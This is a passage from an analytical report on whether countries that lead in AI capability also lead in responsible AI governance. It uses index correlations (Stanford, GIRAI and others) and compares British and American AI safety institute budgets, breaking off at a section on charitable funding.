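The penalty takes no account of how severe the harm is, and it lowers a government's score by at most a tenth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it may fall hardest on open societies, where journalists and campaigners can document misuse. The Netherlands has the highest average before penalties, but a multiplier of 0.90 puts it fifth. Countries that use a lot of AI also have more opportunities to misuse it, so the penalty could make a real link between capability and responsible practice look weaker.

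GIRAI's definition of responsible AI covers much more than safety. The safety and security indicator is one of four in its policy group, so it accounts for 3% of the score before penalties (a quarter of 60% of 20%). Gender equality accounts for 4%. The index also leaves out the conduct of AI companies.

GIRAI covers 21 EU members and credits all of them with EU-wide laws on 10 of the 17 policy indicators, although it assesses implementation country by country. A single EU law can therefore raise 21 scores at once, so treating these countries as independent pieces of evidence would overstate how much the data can show.

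### The AGILE Index and the 24-country assessment

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE) covers 40 countries with 43 indicators. Its four pillars are AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Because the AI development pillar measures capability, the total score is unsuitable as a measure of responsible practice.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to the dangers of advanced AI. The Beijing-based organisation assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information available on 31 August 2026. The indicators fall into six groups:

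- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- monitoring and response
- accountability for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- international cooperation and capacity building

Each indicator has five grades, from S (the highest) to D, and each grade has published conditions. On laws and policies, for example, a country gets a C for having a national AI strategy and ethical principles, and a B for dedicated AI legislation or rules, including some bills that are not yet law. An A also requires regulatory action on a specific AI product. An S requires binding rules for AI in general, for general-purpose models and for AI-generated content. It also requires a strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty, ban or similar decision on a product.

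These explicit conditions make the grades easier to check than an expert's overall impression. But the assessment gives no total score and warns against using it to rank countries. A researcher who wants a single number could count how many of a country's 22 grades are S or A, which the assessment treats as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". That count would be the researcher's own index, and it would weight every indicator equally.

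The two projects are also not fully independent. Zeng Yi and Lu Enmeng helped write both, and Chinese institutions dominate the writing group for the 24-country assessment. Agreement between the two projects is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and GIRAI, though neither fact makes the grades wrong.

### Correlations built in by overlap

If a capability index contains governance indicators, it will correlate with a governance index even when capability and governance have nothing to do with each other. The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that the two are unrelated and vary equally across countries, and that a share w of the capability index actually measures governance. The correlation between the two indices will then be

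w / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

For Stanford, the policy and responsible AI pillars make w about 0.17, which gives a built-in correlation of 0.20. If the IMF's four parts count equally, regulation and ethics make w 0.25 and the correlation 0.32. The problem is most serious for Oxford, where policy capacity, governance and resilience are half of the six pillars, so equal weights give a correlation of 0.71. That would look like strong evidence that capability leaders also lead in safety, even though it comes entirely from how the index is built.

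These figures assume that both indices measure governance identically, but they don't. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the governance parts of the Oxford and IMF indices with three scores for government policy and action from GIRAI's first edition, and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. A built-in correlation would therefore be roughly three-quarters as large as the formula gives, but still about 0.5 for Oxford.

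GIRAI's enabling conditions cause a related problem. Rich countries tend to have affordable devices, strong cybersecurity and reliable public services whether or not they regulate AI, and the readiness indices count similar advantages. For example, New Zealand and Nigeria have almost equal total GIRAI scores, at 45.8 and 45.9, but on AI policy alone New Zealand scores 30 and Nigeria 51. New Zealand makes up the difference almost entirely through its enabling conditions.

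Some of GIRAI's policy indicators also overlap with capability. Reskilling, AI literacy and public sector skills together make up 12% of the score before penalties, four times as much as safety and security. Governments often adopt policies in these areas to spread the use of AI, so the policies could reasonably count as capability investment.

In the World Internet Conference's assessment, the overlap comes from companies. A country can gain credit when domestic organisations publish safety benchmarks, results of attacks on their own models or transparency reports, so a country with few AI developers has fewer ways to gain it. This overlap is partly legitimate, since testing powerful models is responsible practice and only some countries have such models to test. Running the comparison with and without the indicators based on these publications would show how much of a positive result depends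 on them.

| Index | Overlapping indicators | How to remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | National strategy, AI laws, mentions in legislatures, responsible AI papers | Set the weights of both pillars to zero |
| Oxford Insights | Policy capacity, governance and resilience | Use only AI infrastructure and development and diffusion |
| IMF | Regulation and ethics | Average the other three parts |
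| Tortoise | Government strategy and operating environment | Use talent, infrastructure, research, development and commercial scores |
| GIRAI | Enabling conditions; three skills policies | Use the AI policy score, ideally without the skills policies |
| AGILE | AI development | Use the governance instruments score |
| World Internet Conference | Safety research, benchmarks, model testing and disclosures by domestic organisations | Repeat the count without these indicators |

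Removing indicators is better than keeping them and controlling for governance statistically, because that control would also remove the link being tested. Stanford's website makes removal simple, since users can change the weights with sliders.

The responsible AI papers might be worth studying separately, as a rough sign of research effort. The share of a country's papers that concern responsible AI would be more informative than the number, because a country with more AI researchers will submit more papers on every subject.

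### Why the indices disagree

Levy Yeyati compared seven indices: the four capability and readiness indices, AGILE, the first edition of GIRAI, and a general index of digital development from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Among the five that exclude AGILE and GIRAI, the average correlation between pairs was 47%, or 0.47. Adding those two brought it down to 33%. The Inter-American Development Bank's later version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), reports the same range and gives five reasons for the disagreement:

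- **Definitions.** Some indices focus on building AI, and others on using it or coping with its effects.
- **Blind spots in the data.** Patents and strategies published in English are easier to count than informal uses of AI.
- **Time lags.** Indices published in the same year can describe different years.
- **Insensitivity to context.** The same yardstick may not suit both Norway and Nigeria.
- **Misalignment with wider change.** The indicators may miss the changes that a country needs across its economy and institutions.

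Although the average correlations are low, two pairs of indices agree closely, with Oxford and the IMF correlating at 0.93 and Stanford and Tortoise at 0.88. The first pair mostly reflects capable government and general development, while the second reflects the size of a country's AI industry and research. The IMF and Stanford correlate at only 0.32, so "AI leader" means something different in each pair. Some of the disagreement may also arise because each comparison covers a different set of countries and because using raw scores gives outliers such as the United States a lot of influence.

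Scores rise with national wealth more on some of these indices than on others. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, which control for whether a country is in Latin America, countries with twice the income per person score about 5.6 points higher on GIRAI, 4.9 on Oxford's index and 4.7 on the IMF's. On Stanford's index the difference is about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A comparison of GIRAI with Oxford's or the IMF's index is therefore especially likely to reflect differences in wealth.

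Indices can also change what governments do. Levy Yeyati argues that some governments "invest for the index", spending on what raises their scores instead of what their people need. Saudi Arabia, for example, officially aims to rank among the top 15 countries in AI. There is also anecdotal evidence that Latin American governments have published AI strategies in English to gain visibility in the rankings, with almost no budget to carry them out. A new strategy can raise a country's scores for both readiness and responsibility, and so strengthen the correlation between them, without making anyone safer.

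GIRAI partly guards against this by including evidence that policies are being implemented. Adams and colleagues found such evidence in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active policy on a topic. But training courses and workshops count as implementation, and they were far more common than independent oversight bodies, which only 28 countries had.

### Measures for the test

The best capability measure for the main test is Stanford's index limited to three pillars: research and development (42%), economy (33%), and infrastructure (25%). These weights keep the pillars' original proportions. This version contains no governance indicators, has little connection with income per person, and measures the AI research and industry that the claim about capability leaders is about. However, it covers only 36 countries, most of them rich. Private AI investment should serve as a second measure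 because it directly measures part of capability investment in money.

GIRAI's AI policy score is the best measure of responsible practice because it covers the most countries, distinguishes binding laws from promises and leaves out the enabling conditions. It doesn't include GIRAI's penalty for government misuse of AI, so a second analysis should use the final score to see whether the penalty changes the answer. The four policy indicators under trust and safety would give a narrower test, closer to what most people mean by AI safety.

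The other indices work better as checks:

| Check | Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| More countries | Oxford's AI infrastructure and development and diffusion pillars | Whether the result holds beyond the 36 countries in Stanford's index |
| Frontier safety | Number of S and A grades in the World Internet Conference's assessment | Whether capability goes with preparation for advanced AI in particular |
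| Different scorers | AGILE's governance instruments | Whether the result depends on GIRAI's broad, rights-based view of responsibility |

Every version should compare countries of similar income, be repeated without the EU members, and take into account the dates the scores cover. Stanford's published scores describe 2023, GIRAI's evidence ends in September 2025, and the World Internet Conference's ends in August 2026, so none of them covers the White House Accord of September 2026.

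## Testing the link across countries

The countries that lead in AI capability score well above the world average on responsible AI, but no better than other rich countries. Within the leading group, a higher capability score doesn't reliably go with better practice.

### The ten leading countries

The latest capability scores come from *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), which extended Stanford's data to 2024 and used fewer indicators than before. AI Spectrum India, a news site, reports that the number fell from 42 to 23 and that the release merged education, workforce and diversity into a single talent pillar. The next update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

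Ullah, in the online magazine Aigazine, lists the scores of the top ten countries, all of which the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) also covers. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the published scores and are not findings of either project. With only ten countries, they give only a rough answer. In the table, d is a country's Stanford rank minus its GIRAI rank among the ten.

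| Country | Stanford score | Stanford rank | GIRAI score | GIRAI rank (of 135) | GIRAI rank (of these 10) | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78.60 | 1 | 53.34 | 27 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| China | 36.95 | 2 | 43.58 | 42 | 8 | −6 | 36 |
| India | 21.59 | 3 | 41.77 | 46 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| South Korea | 17.24 | 4 | 47.69 | 37 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 16.64 | 5 | 67.27 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
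| Singapore | 16.43 | 6 | 45.21 | 40 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Spain | 16.37 | 7 | 63.27 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| United Arab Emirates | 16.06 | 8 | 38.54 | 55 | 10 | −2 | 4 |
| Japan | 16.04 | 9 | 55.66 | 24 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| Canada | 15.56 | 10 | 55.09 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 36 |

The squares add up to 210, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 210) / (10 × 99) = −0.27.

The capability leaders therefore score slightly lower on responsible AI, but the correlation is well short of the 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten countries. Norway, which has the highest GIRAI score (75.26), is not among Stanford's ten.

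GIRAI's separate scores give a different picture from its total. Each country's rank among the ten is in brackets.

| Country | AI policy | Trust and safety | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51.08 (3) | 59.21 (6) | 72.99 (7) |
| China | 50.90 (4) | 64.16 (3) | 48.51 (10) |
| India | 40.00 (8) | 56.94 (7) | 54.73 (9) |
| South Korea | 42.45 (7) | 63.52 (4) | 76.47 (5) |
| United Kingdom | 70.70 (1) | 66.01 (2) | 81.56 (3) |
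| Singapore | 36.76 (9) | 55.18 (8) | 76.08 (6) |
| Spain | 62.98 (2) | 73.80 (1) | 83.60 (2) |
| United Arab Emirates | 35.89 (10) | 42.82 (10) | 61.44 (8) |
| Japan | 48.66 (5) | 63.50 (5) | 80.06 (4) |
| Canada | 46.33 (6) | 53.10 (9) | 86.66 (1) |
| **Sum of d²** | 128 | 112 | 272 |
| **ρ with Stanford rank** | 0.22 | 0.32 | −0.65 |

Capability has a weak positive correlation with AI policy and with trust and safety. Enabling conditions make the overall correlation negative. China and India rank second and third on capability because of their size rather than their wealth, and they have the weakest enabling conditions of the ten countries.

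The correlation with AI policy, the main measure of responsible practice here, is 0.22. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75, so this result doesn't show whether the link is positive or negative.

Overlap between the indices should, if anything, raise the correlation, so it doesn't explain the weak result. Stanford's total still includes pillars for responsible AI and for policy and governance, and the United States leads on both, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025).

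### How fragile the result is

Only 1.08 points separate fifth place from tenth on Stanford's index. Singapore leads Spain by 0.06 points, and the United Arab Emirates leads Japan by 0.02. If both pairs swapped places, the correlation between capability and AI policy would rise from 0.22 to 0.37, even though nothing important would have changed in those countries.

Stanford's ranks also change a lot between editions. Fattorini and colleagues ranked the United Kingdom third for 2023, and it is now fifth. AI Spectrum India reports that India rose from seventh to third in one year.

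Other capability indices rank different countries first. The Federal Reserve (2025) reports that the United States is third on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, and cautions that how an index chooses and weights its indicators can obscure core measures of AI performance.

Changing the set of countries matters even more. NDTV names France and Germany among the countries behind India. Neither is in the top ten, so both can be added below those ten countries without knowing their exact scores. Swapping the order of the two changes the results by less than 0.01.

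| Countries included | GIRAI total | AI policy | Trust and safety | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Top ten without China and India | −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Top ten without Spain | −0.27 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Top ten plus France and Germany | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.24 | 0.59 |

Adding France and Germany to the original ten countries turns both positive correlations negative. The two countries score above 72 on AI policy, higher than any of the ten, but rank lower on capability. None of the twelve results in the table is statistically significant, though the result of −0.57 comes close.

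France, Germany and Spain share much of their AI law, so adding France and Germany does not add two fully independent cases. The last row is therefore not enough to conclude that capability and responsible practice trade off.

### The United States and China

The United States scores 9.76 points more than China on GIRAI, but the two countries are almost level on AI policy. The gap in their totals therefore does not mean that the American government has done much more about AI.

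GIRAI's published weights allow the gap to be split into its parts:

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 0.6 × (51.08 − 50.90) | 0.11 |
| Civil society | 0.1 × (48.05 − 33.27) | 1.48 |
| Enabling conditions | 0.3 × (72.99 − 48.51) | 7.34 |
| Penalties for government misuse of AI | 4.84 − 4.01 | 0.83 |
| **Total** | | **9.76** |

Three-quarters of the American lead comes from enabling conditions, which a country can have without regulating AI. These conditions still matter because laws work better where courts function and journalists can report violations. But they are poor evidence that building powerful AI leads a government to be careful with it, since most of them existed before the AI industry.

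China scores higher than the United States on trust and safety, 64.16 to 59.21. That dimension covers much more than safety and security, so the higher score doesn't show that China is better prepared for the dangers of frontier models. The United States scores far higher on AI in public service, 62.11 to 31.29. A commentator could use the same index to argue that either country is more responsible.

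### Capability leaders and government misuse

Dividing a country's final GIRAI score by the average of its five dimension scores gives the multiplier that penalizes it for government misuse of AI. Spain's final score is 63.27 and its dimensions average 65.91, so its multiplier is 0.96, which corresponds to one documented category of misuse.

Nine of the ten capability leaders have a penalty, all but Singapore. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of misuse in 35 of the 135 countries in the index, so 26 of the 125 countries outside the top ten, or about a fifth, have a penalty.

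| Documented categories of misuse | Capability leaders |
|---|---|
| None | Singapore |
| One | South Korea, Spain, United Arab Emirates, Japan, Canada |
| Two | United States, India, United Kingdom |
| Four or more | China |

This is the clearest difference between the leaders and everyone else, and it goes against the idea that capability brings responsibility. Some of the difference probably arises because the leaders use AI more, which gives them more opportunities to misuse it.

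The penalties hardly affect the correlation, however. Without them, the figure for GIRAI's total score among the ten moves from −0.27 to −0.22.

### Wealth

The ten leaders average 51 on GIRAI, and the other 125 countries average 34. That difference looks like good evidence that capability and responsible practice go together.

Much of the link disappears when the capability leaders are compared with countries at a similar level of development. GIRAI scores average 55 in the Global North (Adams and colleagues' term for developed economies) and 27 in the Global South. The eight high-income countries among the ten capability leaders average 53. So rich countries with leading AI industries score about the same as developed countries in general.

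The other two leaders, China and India, score well above the average for the Global South, but several Southern countries with no comparable AI industry score even higher, including Brazil (63.30), Chile (61.91), Uruguay (56.99) and the Kyrgyz Republic (51.64). This weakens the case that capability helps in lower-income countries.

Levy Yeyati estimates that scores in GIRAI's first edition were 5.6 points higher for each doubling of income per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the income of another would score about 19 points higher. A tenfold income gap could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the 28-point difference between North and South.

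The difference is largest in binding law. Where a country has an active framework on a policy area, that framework is binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. Between editions, the average number of topics covered by a government's frameworks grew by a larger percentage in the South (83%, from 2.5 to 4.7) than in the North (35%, from 8.2 to 11.1). But the gap still widened, from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

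Lack of money is only one reason why poorer countries have less binding law. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues' report, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that they lack bargaining power because they have to regulate technologies that they depend on and can't yet replace. If he is right, capability itself makes regulation easier, and adjusting for wealth would remove part of that effect. But Dhar's own examples show that dependence doesn't always prevent regulation. Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South, and Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them.

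Wealth doesn't guarantee good practice. Saudi Arabia scores 33.36 and Kuwait 24.03, both below the world average of 35. Nigeria, whose income is a tiny fraction of America's, scores slightly higher than the United States on AI policy, 51.18 to 51.08.

### Wealth can also hide a link

Among the ten capability leaders, wealth may hide a positive link between capability and AI policy rather than create a false one. China and India have high capability but weak enabling conditions, which tend to go with weaker AI policy (the correlation between enabling conditions and policy is 0.39).

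With enabling conditions as a rough stand-in for wealth, the partial correlation between capability and policy is

(0.22 − (−0.65 × 0.39)) / √((1 − 0.65²)(1 − 0.39²)) = 0.69.

This is the most favourable result for the claim about capability leaders in any of these tests, and it is close to the threshold for significance. China's AI policy score, for example, is much higher than expected from its general conditions.

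There are good reasons not to rely on the adjusted correlation. The adjustment depends heavily on China and India, and simply leaving them out gives a correlation of 0.24. Adding France and Germany cuts the adjusted correlation to about 0.4. Calculating a dozen or more correlations on the same few countries is also likely to produce one that looks strong by chance.

A better test would use income per person and all 36 countries in Stanford's index.

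### Why a worldwide link can vanish among the leaders

AI capability and the quality of AI rules can be strongly correlated across the world but uncorrelated among the leading countries. For example, if ten countries with advanced AI industries all have better AI rules than ten countries with almost no AI industry, capability and rules could be strongly correlated across all twenty even if they are unrelated within each group.

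The average rank is 5.5 in the first group and 15.5 in the second, on both measures. Each group is therefore 5 places from the overall average of 10.5, which gives a covariance of 5² = 25. The variance of the ranks from 1 to 20 is (20² − 1)/12 = 33.25. The rank correlation for all twenty countries is then

25 / 33.25 = 0.75.

That would be highly significant in a sample of twenty, even though knowing which of two leading countries was more capable wouldn't help predict which had better rules.

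The real data partly fit this pattern. All ten capability leaders are in the top 55 of GIRAI's 135 countries, and most of the lowest scores are from poor countries with hardly any AI industry, such as Chad (6.51) and South Sudan (4.04). Among the leaders, however, a country's rank on one measure barely predicts its rank on the other.

Arguments for export controls or national champions are about whether one advanced country should be ahead of another. A correlation driven by differences between countries as different as Canada and Chad has no bearing on that question. It is more relevant to whether poorer countries will adopt AI rules as they develop, but even there, wealth and working institutions may matter more than AI capability.

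### One law, many countries

The EU AI Act has a large effect on any worldwide comparison. It produced 51 of the 76 gains in enforceable rules that Adams and colleagues recorded between GIRAI's two editions, and all the other governments in the index account for the remaining 25.

Its influence is clearest in the trust and safety scores. Romania has the lowest score of any EU member, 68.03, but still scores higher than every country outside Europe (Australia comes closest, at 66.56). The gap between the highest and lowest EU members is only 16 points. On AI in public service, where governments have more freedom to choose their own approach, the gap is 56 points, from 22.19 in Croatia to 78.12 in France.

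Because EU members share so much law, they add less evidence than the same number of independent countries. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of countries in a group and r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from what group members have in common. With twenty countries and r = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. A researcher who counted all twenty would think the evidence ten times as plentiful as it was.

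EU membership can also create a correlation in either direction, depending on the sample, because one political decision in Brussels can strengthen AI law across the member states. Members are richer than the world average, so a worldwide sample will show richer countries with stronger AI law. Most members are far behind the United States and China in AI, so a sample of leading AI countries will tend to show the less capable ones with stronger law.

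Leaving out the EU members raises the two capability leaders considerably:

| Measure | US rank, all countries | US rank, outside the EU | China's rank, all countries | China's rank, outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI total | 27 | 11 | 42 | 22 |
| AI policy | 23 | 9 | 26 | 10 |
| Trust and safety | 34 | 14 | 26 | 6 |

Both countries are in the top ten outside the EU on AI policy, a respectable result among more than a hundred countries, but Brazil, Norway, Chile and the United Kingdom are well ahead of them.

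Part of an EU member's score comes from its own national policy. Gobierno de España's *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026) lists Europe's first AI supervisory agency and the EU's first regulatory sandbox, in which 12 Spanish companies tried out the coming rules on 12 AI systems. However, Spain's bill to assign national authorities and set penalties had not yet passed in August 2026, so a country can score high before it enforces the rules.

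A country's score also doesn't apply to its companies. France's score of 70.32 doesn't indicate how Mistral, its best-known AI developer, would do in a safety rating. The scores don't measure government safety budgets either.

### Rankings that put the United States and China first

Oxford Insights compared capability and responsibility in 2020, when it added a ranking of responsible AI use to its readiness index. The United States came first on readiness and 24th of 34 countries on responsible use. The results predate the generative AI boom and the EU AI Act, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they show that the mismatch existed before GIRAI measured it.

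Other rankings support the opposite conclusion. The first edition of the AGILE Index and a governance index released at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai both rank the United States first and China second.

The same two countries led a capability index released at that conference. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and Peking University scored 46 countries on research, infrastructure, industry and other aspects of AI innovation. The United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, with the third country about 20 points behind China. China's score is more than three-quarters of the American score on this index and less than half on Stanford's, but the United States is first and China second on both.

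If the same two countries top both the governance and capability indices, that is evidence for the claim about capability leaders, and it is hard to attribute to chance. How strong the evidence is depends on what the governance indices measure.

AGILE's total score includes its AI development pillar, which measures capability. Adding even a modest amount of capability to a governance score can change who comes first. Suppose an index gave Stanford's capability score a weight of a quarter and GIRAI's AI policy score a weight of three-quarters. The United States would get

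0.25 × 78.60 + 0.75 × 51.08 = 57.96,

and the United Kingdom would get 57.19. The United States would rise from third to first among the ten leaders without a single change to its laws.

Country size is another likely reason for the difference. Larger countries have more agencies, standards bodies and research institutes, and take part in more international negotiations. An index that adds up such activity will favour the United States and China for some of the same reasons that Stanford's totals do. GIRAI puts more weight on how many topics a country's rules cover and whether they are binding, so a small country can score as highly as a large one.

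Neither approach is wrong. Total governance activity matters if the concern is whether anyone is testing the most powerful models, because only a few countries have such models to test. Coverage and legal force matter more to someone who wants protection from a harmful AI system. The claim about capability leaders looks stronger when judged by total activity than by coverage and legal force.

Even on the first view, a country can rank at the top and still be poorly prepared. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The share was also below 30% for a relatively stable capacity to restrict what an AI system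 can do once it is in use.

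## Government and charitable money for AI safety

A country's policy scores are a poor guide to what it spends on AI safety. The American government spends several times as much on AI as the British government, but only about a seventh as much on its AI safety institute. Charitable funders gave about six times the two institutes' combined yearly budgets to AI safety in 2025.

### Britain and the United States

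Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain's science and technology department plans to give AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £240 million over those four years (DSIT, 2025). Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this £240 million is part of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. AISI's share is 12%, and the rest pays for other parts of the plan, including a twentyfold expansion of public AI computing and a unit to back British AI companies.

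CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has $11.0 million in fiscal 2026 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The administration requested $2.8 billion that year for AI research and development across the federal government, according to the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual report of NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. CAISI's funding equals 0.4% of that request (11/2,800).

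The table converts pounds at $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's budget for one year | £60m ($81m), 2026–27 | $11m, fiscal 2026 |
| Public AI money, as published | £2bn over four years | $2.8bn for one year (requested) |
| Public AI money per year | £500m ($671m) | $2.8bn |
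| Safety share of that money | 12% | 0.4% |

The United States puts more public money into AI than Britain does, but Britain gives its safety institute more, both in total and as a share of public AI funding. With only two countries, chance alone would produce this reversal half the time, so it provides hardly any evidence about countries beyond these two. Extending the test to the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and China would require each one's safety institute budget and a comparable total for public AI funding over the same years.

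DSIT says AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year over the next few years is meant to maintain its current operations. Over the same period, the AI research budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, is due to rise from £143 million to £397 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. These plans give a first estimate of zero for the elasticity of AISI's budget with respect to UKRI's AI research budget.

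The government has since changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. If AISI gets this money in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will reach £100 million a year. The elasticity would then be

ln(100/60) / ln(397/143) = 0.5.

AISI would grow, but its budget would still fall from 42% to 25% of the size of UKRI's AI research budget.

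In the United States, the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 while cutting the laboratory programmes of its parent agency, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The same budget proposal includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*), about 43 times CAISI's proposed budget.

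CAISI does not have the $28 million yet. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorization only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes 2027 funding levels as unsettled, with the current stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

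### How the choice of total changes the share

A different choice of total can make either government look like the leader.

| Safety money | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| UK: £240m for AISI | £2bn for the Action Plan | 12% |
| UK: £240m for AISI | £3.6bn for the Action Plan and UKRI's AI funding | 6.7% |
| UK: £240m for AISI | £58.5bn for all DSIT research | 0.4% |
| US: $11m for CAISI | $2.8bn for federal AI research | 0.4% |
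| US: $55m for all of NIST's AI work | $2.8bn for federal AI research | 2% |
| US: $10m for CAISI | $55m for all of NIST's AI work | 18% |

The £3.6 billion includes the £1.6 billion that UKRI has allocated directly to AI over four years, according to the British government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. UKRI will spend some of that on DSIT's behalf, so the £1.6 billion may overlap with the rest of the total. If it does, the true share is between 6.7% and 12%.

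The last two rows use figures from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money for NIST. The letter gives CAISI's 2026 allocation as $10 million, slightly below NIST's own figure. The numbers behind the American 18% and the British 0.4% are correct, but comparing the two percentages would give the misleading impression that the United States takes safety far more seriously.

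Britain still spends a larger share on safety when both countries' totals are for AI. The American share is 2% even if all of NIST's AI work counts as safety, compared with 6.7% for the lower of the two British figures. The United States would need to spend about $187 million of its $2.8 billion on safety to reach 6.7%.

### Safety work inside general research

It may be spending that much. NITRD counts research on AI security, resilience and evaluation methods as part of ordinary AI research. An earlier NITRD budget page lists the ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as an example of what its core AI category covers, and many safety researchers would consider that part of their field. None of this work has a budget line called "safety", so a share based on CAISI alone is a minimum.

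British figures have the same gap, since UKRI also funds AI research through its general budget. Adding up named programmes can instead overstate the total. For example, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund that gives grants of up to £200,000. AISI runs the fund, so adding the £5 million to AISI's budget would probably count it twice.

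The totals also include a lot of research that does little to make AI more powerful, such as projects that use AI to read medical scans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to spend $1.12 billion on AI in 2025, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT research and development spending analysis*. That is about a third of the $3.32 billion the administration requested for all federal AI research that year. Even if the 2026 total were cut by a third to exclude NIH, CAISI's share would still be only about 0.6%.

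### Military and classified spending

Official sources disagree about how much AI spending is military. The NITRD page calls its totals "nondefense", but its list of agencies includes several parts of the Defense Department. The 2025 plans include $314 million for the research agency DARPA and $233 million for the rest of the department, which together make up 28% of core AI research spending.

Stanford HAI counts awards instead of research budgets, and its results differ. The US government awarded $5.86 billion for AI in 2024: $5.05 billion in grants, $0.69 billion in contracts and $0.12 billion in other transaction agreements, a more flexible type of deal. The Defense Department accounted for 74% of the contracts and other transaction agreements but only 2% of the grants, or about 12% of the total.

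Removing either percentage from the American total would leave CAISI's share at around half a per cent. Classified programmes are a bigger unknown because they probably do not appear in these totals. They could include both building and testing military AI, so leaving them out could make the safety share look too high or too low.

### Multi-year sums

AISI's £240 million covers four years, so its annual budget is about seven times CAISI's. The total is easy to mistake for an annual figure, which would make AISI's budget appear 29 times as large.

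Averages can also mislead. UKRI's £1.6 billion over four years averages £400 million a year, but its AI research budget starts at £143 million. Even if that budget rose to its final level of £397 million in the second year, the four-year total would be only £1.33 billion, so the £1.6 billion and the AI research budget must cover different things.

Data on government contracts have a similar problem. British public bodies committed $454.4 million to AI contracts in 2024 and German ones $206.6 million, according to Stanford HAI. But many of these contracts are long-term agreements recorded at their maximum possible value. The European figures also leave out grants, which made up 86% of the American total. Stanford HAI therefore presents Europe and the United States separately, since comparing Germany's $206.6 million directly with America's $5.86 billion would greatly exaggerate the gap.

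### What counts as government safety spending

The British announcement in October 2026 lists four items under "AI Security":

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| Centre for finding software weaknesses | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| **Total** | **£415m** |

Only the £120 million is clearly for studying the dangers of AI systems themselves. The other three items mostly fund the use of AI to detect diseases, find software weaknesses and defend networks. These items could arguably count as safety spending too, because some of those threats will come from people misusing AI. Counting these items would more than triple the new British safety money.

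Companies also pay for part of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, compared with £100 million from the government. The credits make a public safety programme look larger, but they cost OpenAI and Anthropic much less than their face value if the companies have spare computing power.

Not all of CAISI's budget is for safety. Gates and Szakal list several uses for the extra $17 million, including testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, speeding up AI innovation, and promoting the worldwide adoption of American AI. A strict count of safety spending would exclude the money for promoting American products, but the budget doesn't list it separately.

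Counting research papers avoids some of these problems, because the count includes safety work funded by general grants. The measure to use is a country's share of the world's AI safety papers divided by its share of all AI papers. A country with 20% of the safety papers and 10% of the AI papers would score 2, meaning that its researchers specialise in safety. The result would depend heavily on the method of identifying safety papers. A keyword search for "robustness", for example, would pick up many papers about making image recognition more accurate in bad light. The measure would also miss work that companies choose not to publish, which matters most for the United States.

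### Charitable funding

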